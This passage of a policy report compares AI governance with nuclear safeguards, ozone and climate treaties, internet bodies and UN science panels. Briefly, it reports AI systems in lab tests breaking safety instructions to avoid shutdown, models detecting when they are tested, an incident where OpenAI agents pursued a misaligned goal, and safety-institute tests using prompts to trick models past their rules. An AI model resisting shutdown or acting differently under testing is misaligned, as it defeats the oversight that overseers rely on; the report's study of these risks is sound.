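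States became less willing to accept common rules once they expected to profit from space. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and provides for an international system to manage them. It has had 17 parties since Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and none of them is a leading space power. In October 2020 the United States and seven partners instead signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles drawn up outside the UN on matters such as sharing scientific data, avoiding interference and extracting resources. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026, but not Russia or China, which plan their own lunar station. The accords include no inspections. Like Pax Silica, they show that a leading power can attract partners quickly with non-binding rules and useful projects, while its main rivals stay outside.

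### Twenty-five kilograms and 10²⁶ operations

A limit is easier to check if the dangerous amount stays the same. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, for highly enriched uranium, and 8 kilograms for plutonium. Iran's missing stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium, enriched to at most 60%, contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

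These values have not changed since at least 1980, although experts dispute them. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, which makes the change politically contentious in an organisation that is always short of money.

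Several AI proposals use a similar number, such as 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Threefold may now be too low, given the recent speed-up that Amodei reports, so the table also includes a tenfold yearly gain as an illustration, not a measurement. The table shows what a developer would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. It assumes a 100-day run on chips that each average 5×10¹⁴ operations a second, about half the top speed of an H100.

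| Time from now | Operations, threefold gain a year | Chips | Operations, tenfold gain a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 23,000 | 10²⁶ | 23,000 |
| 1 year | 3.3×10²⁵ | 7,700 | 10²⁵ | 2,300 |
| 2 years | 1.1×10²⁵ | 2,600 | 10²⁴ | 230 |
| 3 years | 3.7×10²⁴ | 860 | 10²³ | 23 |

After three years of threefold annual gains, the developer could stay 27 times below the limit and still build the model the limit was meant to catch. The run would also be far easier to hide, because 860 such chips draw about one megawatt, as a large office building might, while a cluster of 23,000 draws roughly 30 megawatts, which a power company would notice. If the gains were tenfold each year, the cluster would fit in a small room.

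If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell this fast, it would drop from 25 kilograms today to less than one kilogram in three years. By Moore's reasoning, inspectors who now visit every month would then have to visit almost every day.

Governments could cut the limit each year to keep up, but every cut would bring more companies under inspection. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also add a substantial safety margin, because tests of a model's abilities are still imprecise. The calculation itself is uncertain, since gains measured on large runs may not carry over fully to small ones.

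The IAEA's practice suggests a better use for such a number. The agency uses a significant quantity to help decide how closely it must look, not as an allowance that states may hold without supervision, and governments account for much smaller amounts as well. An AI agency could likewise keep accounts of all advanced chips in sizeable clusters and use the threshold only to decide where to look first. Better algorithms would still increase the number of clusters that matter, but they would not make the accounts worthless.

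### How far the comparison holds

The strongest similarity between nuclear technology and AI is that both depend on scarce physical goods that few suppliers can make. However, chips give off no radiation, so inspectors cannot find them with a radiation detector. Belfield describes a possible substitute for the IAEA's cameras, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.

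AI stops resembling nuclear material once a model is trained, because copying its weights leaves the original in place, whereas stealing 25 kilograms of uranium leaves a gap in the accounts. The IAEA also tries to detect a diversion within roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, but a copied model can be used almost immediately. Checks on AI would therefore have to work before or during training, and only good security could protect the finished model.

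Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies build most frontier AI. Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than critics suggest, because international inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Secrecy is a harder problem. An enrichment plant is separate from the rest of the economy, so a visit reveals little about a country's conventional weapons or banks. A data centre might run an airline's chatbot alongside a model for military planning, so an inspector could learn much more than the treaty required.

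Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, whereas people still argue about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This disagreement makes a treaty less likely, but agreement would not be enough to produce one. The Baruch Plan failed within 17 months of Hiroshima, and the NPT took another two decades.

Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the analogy. In her view, nuclear history offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, helps identify approaches that will fail and makes ambitious proposals credible enough to discuss. The review supports these modest claims, but she included only works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so she was unlikely to find many researchers who consider the comparison useless. One study in the review argues that verifying AI limits could become about as manageable as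 verifying nuclear arms control if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Nobody has yet tested this forecast at scale.

### What would settle the question

Governments could run a trial to test whether compliance with an AI treaty can be checked, without first agreeing on a limit. In 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, before their governments had agreed to ban any. In an AI trial, a host would run several undeclared training runs of different sizes in a working data centre, and foreign inspectors would try to find them. The results would show how many runs the inspectors missed, how often they raised a false alarm and what commercial or military secrets they learned. The IAEA plans its work around the probability of detecting a diversion of a given amount of nuclear material, and an AI treaty would need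 a comparable figure.

Researchers would also have to measure every year how much compute a dangerous ability requires. If it still requires tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on a few hundred sites. If a few dozen are enough, even excellent inspectors would have too many places to search, and a limit on training would fail for that ability.

The political part is harder to test, but a trial could show a good deal about it if the right countries hosted it. A trial in Switzerland would show only that the instruments work. If the United States and China each let the other's inspectors into one large data centre, they would show that they can accept some exposure to a rival, which Stalin refused to do. Even then, it would remain uncertain, given North Korea's case, whether other governments would act on what the inspectors found.

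## Do voluntary pledges and non-state bodies work? Lessons from climate and the internet

A report of cheating changes little unless somebody acts on it, and few international bodies can force governments or companies to comply. Many AI proposals therefore rely on pledges, technical standards or pressure from other members. These methods have been used for decades in climate agreements and internet governance, and have worked best where a country or company lost something by staying out.

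### The ozone treaty that kept tightening

In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to study and protect the ozone layer but did not require them to cut any chemical. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. The limits are legally binding, but the protocol has no inspectors or central enforcer. Three features explain much of its success.

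Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to those countries and importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose most of its foreign customers for CFCs or, if it made none, its suppliers.

Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply with the protocol. In 1990 members also agreed on a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching, for example when an Indian refrigerator factory needs new equipment. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for such support.

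Under the Montreal Protocol, experts review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then vote to lower the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change needs a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both rich and poor members, and binds every member without fresh ratification. The treaty originally required a 50% cut in CFCs, but by 1992 members had agreed that industrial countries would phase them out almost completely by 1996.

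All 198 parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol originally targeted. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol can work without inspectors, as one case of cheating shows. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again. Anyone with good enough instruments can measure CFCs in the air, but a secret AI training run leaves no similar trace in the air.

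### Kyoto's binding targets

Climate negotiators tried to repeat this success. They signed a framework convention in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which gave nearly 40 industrialised countries binding targets. Together, these targets would have cut the countries' emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets.

The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would exempt developing countries from limits or seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it and promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2011 they were well above that level. Its environment minister said that compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.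 That December, Canada gave notice that it would withdraw, and it left the protocol a year later.

The Kyoto Protocol formally penalized countries that missed their emissions targets by making them make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But each country had to agree to its next target and could leave with a year's notice, so the penalty only worked on countries that wanted to stay.

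The 36 countries that took part throughout all met their targets, nine of them by buying emission credits from abroad. But emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed along with their economies before countries negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, so this is weaker evidence for binding targets than it looks. Global emissions kept rising, mostly in countries without targets.

### Paris and its pledges

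The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target but requires it to submit a new one every five years, and each is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Governments must also report on their progress, and every five years they review what all the pledges add up to. They have no legal duty to reach their targets, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

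When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections pointed to 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that UNEP's October 2026 assessment projects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

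It is harder to say how much of this improvement the Paris Agreement caused. Wind and solar power have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, partly because of subsidies and factories that existed before 2015. UNEP's 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but some governments would have adopted them without the agreement. Changes in method also explain part of the lower projections, including about a third of the 0.3°C improvement that UNEP reported in 2025.

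The pledges are also too weak to meet the agreement's goals. If governments kept all their new pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's most ambitious remaining path, which would bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, requires a 45% cut. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

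Governments have been slow to meet even the duty to submit a pledge. New plans were due in 2025, but by the end of September only 60 parties had submitted or announced a target for 2035. A year later, about two thirds of countries had submitted one. Pressure from other members seems to get most governments to write a plan, but not an adequate one.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
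|---|---|---|---|
| Who has targets? | All members, with more time for poorer ones | Industrialised countries | All members |
| Who sets them? | Members together, by vote if necessary | Negotiators, for a fixed period | Each country for itself |
| What does an outsider lose? | Trade in the controlled chemicals | Very little | Very little |
| Who helps poorer members? | A fund that pays agreed extra costs | Mainly buyers of emission credits | Several funds and donor governments |
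| What happened? | Members phased out about 99% of the chemicals | Remaining members complied, but global emissions rose | Emissions grew more slowly, but have not clearly peaked |

### The American withdrawal

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the first Trump administration gave notice in November 2019 and left a year later, and President Biden rejoined in 2021. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard EELP, a university programme on environmental law.

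President Trump is also taking the country out of the underlying convention. On 7 January he signed an order to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026), states that the exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) explains that only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement. A future president would therefore have to bring the country back into the convention before rejoining the agreement.

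UNEP's lead author expects the change in US policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century. That is serious, but the other pledges remain in place because no country's target legally depends on another's. A binding treaty would not necessarily have kept the United States in, since it never joined the Kyoto Protocol, which was binding. Membership alone also achieved little, as US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, while the United States was still a party to the agreement.

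### Rough consensus and running code

The internet's technical rules come mostly from bodies that governments do not control. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of the protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data. It has no formal members and takes no votes. A new standard usually develops like this:

1. Somebody posts a draft online, where anyone can read and criticise it.
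2. A working group discusses it on an open mailing list and at meetings.
3. The group's chairs decide whether there is "rough consensus". They look at whether the group has properly considered each technical objection, not at how many people support it. At meetings they may ask people to hum for or against an idea, which gives a sense of the room without a count.
4. The wider IETF comments, and a steering group reviews the text.
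5. The IETF publishes the standard free of charge, and software makers and network operators decide whether to use it.

Under this method, five people who have answered every technical point can prevail over a hundred who object without giving a reason. One person with a serious unanswered objection can delay a draft that everyone else likes. To reach the highest grade, a standard also needs at least two independently written versions that work together. Participants speak for themselves, although many work for large technology companies, which can afford to send more engineers than a university or a small country can.

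IETF standards are voluntary, but if a company invents its own way of sending email, its customers cannot write to anyone else. This loss of connection penalizes the company as a fine might, and it does so immediately, without a court or an inspector.

This pressure is much weaker when a standard mainly benefits other people. Since 2000, the IETF has advised network operators to block outgoing traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to knock websites offline. Many networks still don't follow the advice, because the operator bears the cost of blocking but the protected websites usually belong to other networks' customers. Adoption can also be slow when the old system still works. The IETF published IPv6, which provides far more internet addresses, in the 1990s, yet only about half of Google's users connect with it today.

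### How ICANN left American supervision

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numbers that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists endings such as .org and .de with the servers responsible for each. Until the late 1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, managed much of this system under US government contracts. In 1998 the government decided to hand the work to a private non-profit organisation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The US Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN and had to approve changes to the root zone.

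Other governments disliked this arrangement, and Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance increased the pressure to end it. In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its role, but said it would not accept a replacement led by governments. Companies, engineers, civil-society groups and governments spent two years on a plan that gave them collective powers over ICANN, including the power to remove its board. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to block it, and the government's contract expired on 1 October 2016.

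ICANN's power comes from contracts, which let it apply rules across borders without a treaty. It has contracts with the companies that run domain endings such as .com and with those that sell domain names to the public, and the sellers must include certain terms in their contracts with customers. If a trader in Brazil registers a .com name that copies a Kenyan company's trademark, the company can complain to a private panel. If the panel orders a transfer, the seller has to carry it out unless the trader goes to court in time.

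Network operators accept ICANN's root zone, the master list of internet endings such as .com, because nearly everyone else does. A rival list is technically possible, but most people couldn't reach a website whose ending appeared only on that list. ICANN has also kept its role narrow. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to disable Russia's internet endings, saying its job was to keep the system working, not to punish countries.

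ICANN is only partly an example of governance without states. The American government controlled the root zone from the start, so it could choose who would take over, and it then supervised ICANN for 18 years. ICANN also relies on courts to enforce its contracts. AI has no comparable list that all systems depend on and that one government or company controls.

### A forum that never decides

In 2005 governments could not agree on who should control the internet, so they asked the UN to set up the Internet Governance Forum, which has met every year since 2006. Governments, companies, engineers and activists take part, but they do not negotiate texts or make decisions. The same is largely true of participants in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI.

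The UN review of December 2025 made the forum permanent, so the General Assembly no longer has to renew its mandate. The forum still has no power to negotiate, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain. In May 2026 a group of experts published 68 recommendations, including longer-term planning and more useful results. The forum is also setting up four policy networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and infrastructure. Its next meeting is in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026.

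Since 2005, some governments have wanted an intergovernmental body with a negotiating mandate. Critics feared that a separate track for governments would eventually turn the forum into such a body, so the experts recommended a "Government Dialogue" within existing events instead.

The forum has helped people meet and share practical knowledge, and more than 170 national and regional forums have formed around it. But it is hard to find a company or government that changed a major policy because of it. The forum's permanence is good evidence that governments value a place to talk, though it does little to show that talking changes what they do. The IETF and ICANN had more effect because operators needed what those bodies produced.

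### What AI governance could borrow

**Club benefits.** An AI agreement could reserve something valuable for its members, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade. Belfield would reserve chips, and Trager and others would use trade barriers against uncertified countries. Middle powers lack the chips, but they could offer access to their markets. The European Union has about 450 million inhabitants, and most American developers have so far adapted to its rules to keep selling there. A larger group of countries with a common test for models would have more leverage. But this leverage mostly covers models on sale, so a developer could still run a dangerous model inside its own laboratory.

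**Finance for poorer members.** The Multilateral Fund pays for meeting a specific duty, so donors and recipients both know what the money is for. Guterres's proposed AI fund is much broader. A narrower fund could pay for the staff and computing power that a country needs to test models or investigate incidents. Equal seats for rich and poor countries would also make the fund less dependent on one donor than WAICO is likely to be.

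Governments can first agree on a framework that sets general aims, regular meetings and a procedure for later decisions, then add protocols with specific duties as they learn more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* describes the agreements of 1992 as the foundation for later climate accords. The same method would let countries join an AI framework before they agree on how dangerous AI is. A first protocol could cover incident reports, and a later one could cover AI that helps people make biological weapons.

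The danger is that the framework becomes a substitute for the protocols. Ozone negotiators went from a convention to limits in two years, but climate negotiators took 23 years to go from a convention to an agreement with pledges from nearly every country. Ozone was an easier problem, but voting rules also mattered. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits by vote, while members of the climate convention never agreed on a voting rule and still decide important matters by consensus. An AI framework would need a voting rule from the start. ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, so the framework would also need reviews far more often than every five years.

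Microsoft wants industry standards to underpin both national rules and international agreements. The internet's history supports this where a standard helps a company reach customers. It gives less reason to expect companies to voluntarily adopt an expensive safety test that mostly benefits outsiders. A law or a large buyer would probably have to make such a test a condition of sale.

### Does AI have anything to connect?

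Critics of the internet comparison say that AI has no equivalent of interconnection. DENIC attributes this view mainly to people in technology companies and computer science. They argue that the critical resources for AI are data and algorithms, which, unlike domain names, don't need global coordination. A chatbot works even if its developer ignores every other developer. People from the internet community reply that AI depends on the internet, and that principles such as openness and accountability apply to both. The principles do apply to both, but they don't give anyone the power to disconnect a careless developer.

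Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* suggests creating an artificial bottleneck. Customers often reach powerful models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. A new organisation, started by the European Union, would license the APIs of high-risk models and could remove a developer from its register or revoke access keys. Licensed APIs might also use internet addresses ending in .aiapi, a domain that ICANN would help create.

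The .bank domain is a precedent, since its operator admits only verified banks that meet its security rules. But ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate the services that use domain names, so the new organisation would have to do the checking. A developer could also offer its model at an ordinary .com address, so the register would constrain developers only if cloud companies, banks or governments refused to use unlicensed models. Bayer acknowledges other ways around it, including unregistered APIs and systems that a company uses only internally. Openly released models would also escape it, since people can run them without an API.

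AI agents are a better counterexample to the critics' argument, because they do need to connect to other companies' systems. An agent that books a trip has to deal with an airline, a hotel and a payment company. Developers already share protocols for this, such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and competitors including OpenAI and Google adopted. If banks accepted only agents with a verified identity and a responsible owner, most developers would supply both without a treaty. This could help investigators trace an agent that caused damage, but it would not affect how a company trains a frontier model.

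### Substitutes and powerful companies

Another objection is that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because companies could replace CFCs at a tolerable cost, whereas no harmless product does everything a frontier model does. Defenders of the comparison can reply that many uses of CFCs had no good substitute on the market in 1987, and that the limits gave companies a reason to develop one. They can add that AI regulators need not replace the whole model. Few customers want help making a virus, so a developer could remove or block that ability and lose little revenue. The reply fails where the dangerous ability is also valuable, as with finding security flaws in software or carrying out AI research. For those abilities, AI is more like fossil fuels in the 1990s, and the Paris record suggests that voluntary pledges would slow the growth of the danger only slightly.

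Having few producers makes an agreement easier if they expect to do well under it. CFC production was concentrated, and the American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, came to support international limits partly because it could sell the replacements. AI development is also concentrated in a few companies with a great deal of money at stake. Critics expect this to weaken any rule, but some of these companies may be in a similar position to DuPont, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slowdown that would also apply to their rivals. They might still support only rules that protect their lead. Voting rights for other countries, and experts whom the companies do not pay, would reduce this risk.

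Voluntary reporting has not yet overcome these interests. DENIC notes that some relevant developers do not feel obliged to report under the G7's Hiroshima code, and companies lose little by not taking part.

### What evidence would settle the question

Voluntary pledges are hard to evaluate because careful companies may be the most likely to sign them. A fair test would compare similar companies before and after some of them joined, using outside tests of their models as well as their own reports. In the Hiroshima questionnaire, most organisations with AI agents did not report checking what those agents could access, which gives such a test a baseline. If most of them add this check by the next round and similar companies outside the scheme do not, the scheme probably deserves some of the credit.

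That change would still cost companies little. To find out whether companies keep pledges when doing so would lose them money, researchers would need cases in which a company found a serious danger shortly before a profitable release, with a competitor ready to launch. If signatories repeatedly delayed release in such cases and other companies did not, the case for binding rules would be weaker. If both groups released on time, more pledges of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

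Several governments could find out sooner whether club benefits work by agreeing to buy AI for their hospitals and tax offices only from developers that pass a common outside test. Within a year or two, they would see whether developers took the test, left those markets, or sold a safer version there and changed nothing elsewhere.

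## Can shared science bring governments to agree?

A common test for AI models is useful only if the governments that require it agree on what to measure and what counts as a bad result. Supporters of joint science think shared evidence can produce this agreement. Sceptics reply that governments disagree mostly because their interests differ, so better evidence would not resolve their disagreements. The longest-running attempt to build agreement through shared science is on climate change.

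### How the climate panel writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Its unpaid authors assess what other scientists have published, in four steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline and nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected scientists choose the authors.
2. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
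3. Governments and experts comment on a second draft.
4. Governments meet the authors and go through a short summary for policymakers line by line. They have to agree on every sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report.

The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who addressed about 78,000 comments. A full report cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

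Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later. In 1995 even oil exporters accepted a summary that found a "discernible" human influence on the climate, and by 2021 governments had approved the word "unequivocal". But the procedure also lets governments remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they approved a summary only after cutting figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report.

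A government can also approve a summary and then refuse to act on it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the report.

The IPCC has probably helped governments agree on goals. Its first report came out two years before the climate convention, and Britain adopted its net-zero target in 2019 on advice that drew heavily on the IPCC's 1.5°C report. The IPCC has done much less to settle who should cut emissions and who should pay. Global emissions rose by more than a third between 1990 and 2021, even as the scientific findings became firmer.

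### Forty scientists and a recorded vote

When governments negotiated the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, they disagreed about how much of this model to copy. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the compromise, governments appoint the members but do not approve what they write.

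The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. These members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

The Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on its members. On 12 February 2026 the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because the Russian nominee had links to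 a state-owned bank. Another 72 countries did not vote, so 61% of the UN's membership voted for the list.

The United States objected to the UN's role before the panel had made any scientific claims, and no report could have resolved that objection. China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue, while Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

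The panel cannot prescribe policy in its reports, and neither it nor the Dialogue can cover military AI. The panel therefore leaves out chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military, so it can only partly help governments that want to ban AI-assisted biological weapons.

### What the first report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) concludes that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in the first months of 2026. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. One study the panel cites found that the length of the software tasks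 that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

They found that control of AI systems had not kept up. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own products, and governments mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

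The benefits and harms of AI are unevenly distributed. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the models work well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025.

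The panel's members draw no firm conclusion about AI's effect on jobs, or about how much more likely it makes an engineered pandemic. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect. The members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence on whether any of them work. They do not say whether governments should choose a treaty or voluntary reports.

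They call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late. This accurately describes the dispute between supporters of a treaty and those who want to wait, but doesn't resolve it, because two governments can accept the dilemma and still disagree about whether acting too early or too late would be worse.

### Advice without recommendations

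Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere.

The boundary is hard to keep. The members call a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, and say Guterres's proposed fund may help poorer countries. Bengio also asked the Security Council in September to support licences for frontier AI, which gives governments that oppose licences a reason to doubt the neutrality of a panel he co-chairs.

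The panel published its first thematic brief the same month, on the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. The brief defines loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members found that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: an AI system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. They did not predict a severe loss of control. They also gave a more ordinary explanation, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity.

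The brief came out on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met on AI safety. Line-by-line approval would have made that timing impossible. But without such approval, no government has accepted the definition of an incident, and the United States and China still have to agree on one.

Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the first report had widened the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building to include safety. The evidence for a larger effect is poor. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue heard the panel present its findings in Geneva but listed no area of convergence on safety. As the NYU Center on International Cooperation notes, they wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers nearly everything a new agreement would have to settle.

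### Who checks the checkers?

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked how outsiders could know that the panel was independent. The members name their donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and they published no declarations of their own interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

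The panel's members warn against relying on developers' own safety tests, yet Tucker and colleagues find that many of the panel's claims about AI's abilities rest on work by developers or people close to them. For example, OpenAI paid for many of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. Tucker and colleagues also suspect that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe reflects the interests of prominent members. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report's neutral definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

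In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, and the brief on OpenAI's agents is unflattering to the company. But without individual declarations, readers have to take the members' independence on trust.

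Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments could filter the panel's texts. The panel has a good answer to this, since its members had full discretion over the July report and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Disagreement among scientists is a harder problem. The General Assembly asked the members to document where scientists differ, but they published a "broad consensus" and added that no member had to endorse every point. If the Chinese and American members disagreed about loss of control, for example, their governments would learn more from an explanation of why they disagreed than from wording both members could accept.

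### The report that began at Bletchley

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the Scientific Panel and narrower, covering only the abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The countries at the 2023 summit in Bletchley commissioned it, and Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the text.

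The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. TIME reported that the United States had withheld its support from the second. The experts did not need American consent, so they published it anyway. By contrast, one determined government can delay an IPCC summary for days.

| | IPCC | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
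|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes? | Hundreds of unpaid scientists | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | Independent experts under one chair |
| What can governments do to the text? | Change or block lines of the summary | Nothing | Comment through their advisers |
| How long does it take? | Six to seven years for a cycle | Three months for the first report, then a year | About a year, with updates |
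| Who stands behind the findings? | Member governments, for the summary | The members, by "broad consensus" | The experts |

Tanner and colleagues' participants saw the two AI reports converge on many risks, including biosecurity, lost jobs and cyberattacks. But the reports are not independent of each other. Bengio leads both, the panel's members cite the Safety Report, and the phrase "evidence dilemma" comes from that report's first edition. So the agreement between them is better evidence of what one large circle of researchers thinks than of what two separate groups discovered.

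### Testing the same models

Governments can also do science together. The network of AI safety institutes has run several joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

Singapore's institute led the next exercise, in which nine members tested two open models in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, including attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules. Both the safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers varied between languages, so a regulator in Nairobi can't simply adopt a score from an English-language test. In a third exercise, in 2025, members tested AI agents for fraud,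 cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. They reported mainly on method because testing agents was still so new.

These results are modest and come from models that anyone could download. But they concern consistent testing, which governments would need for almost any agreement, because two inspectors who get different scores from the same model cannot enforce a common limit.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members then were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which the American government had already dropped from the name of its own institute. The United States stayed in the network but two months later voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's members. Its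 government seems more willing to work with other countries on measuring AI than to accept shared conclusions about it.

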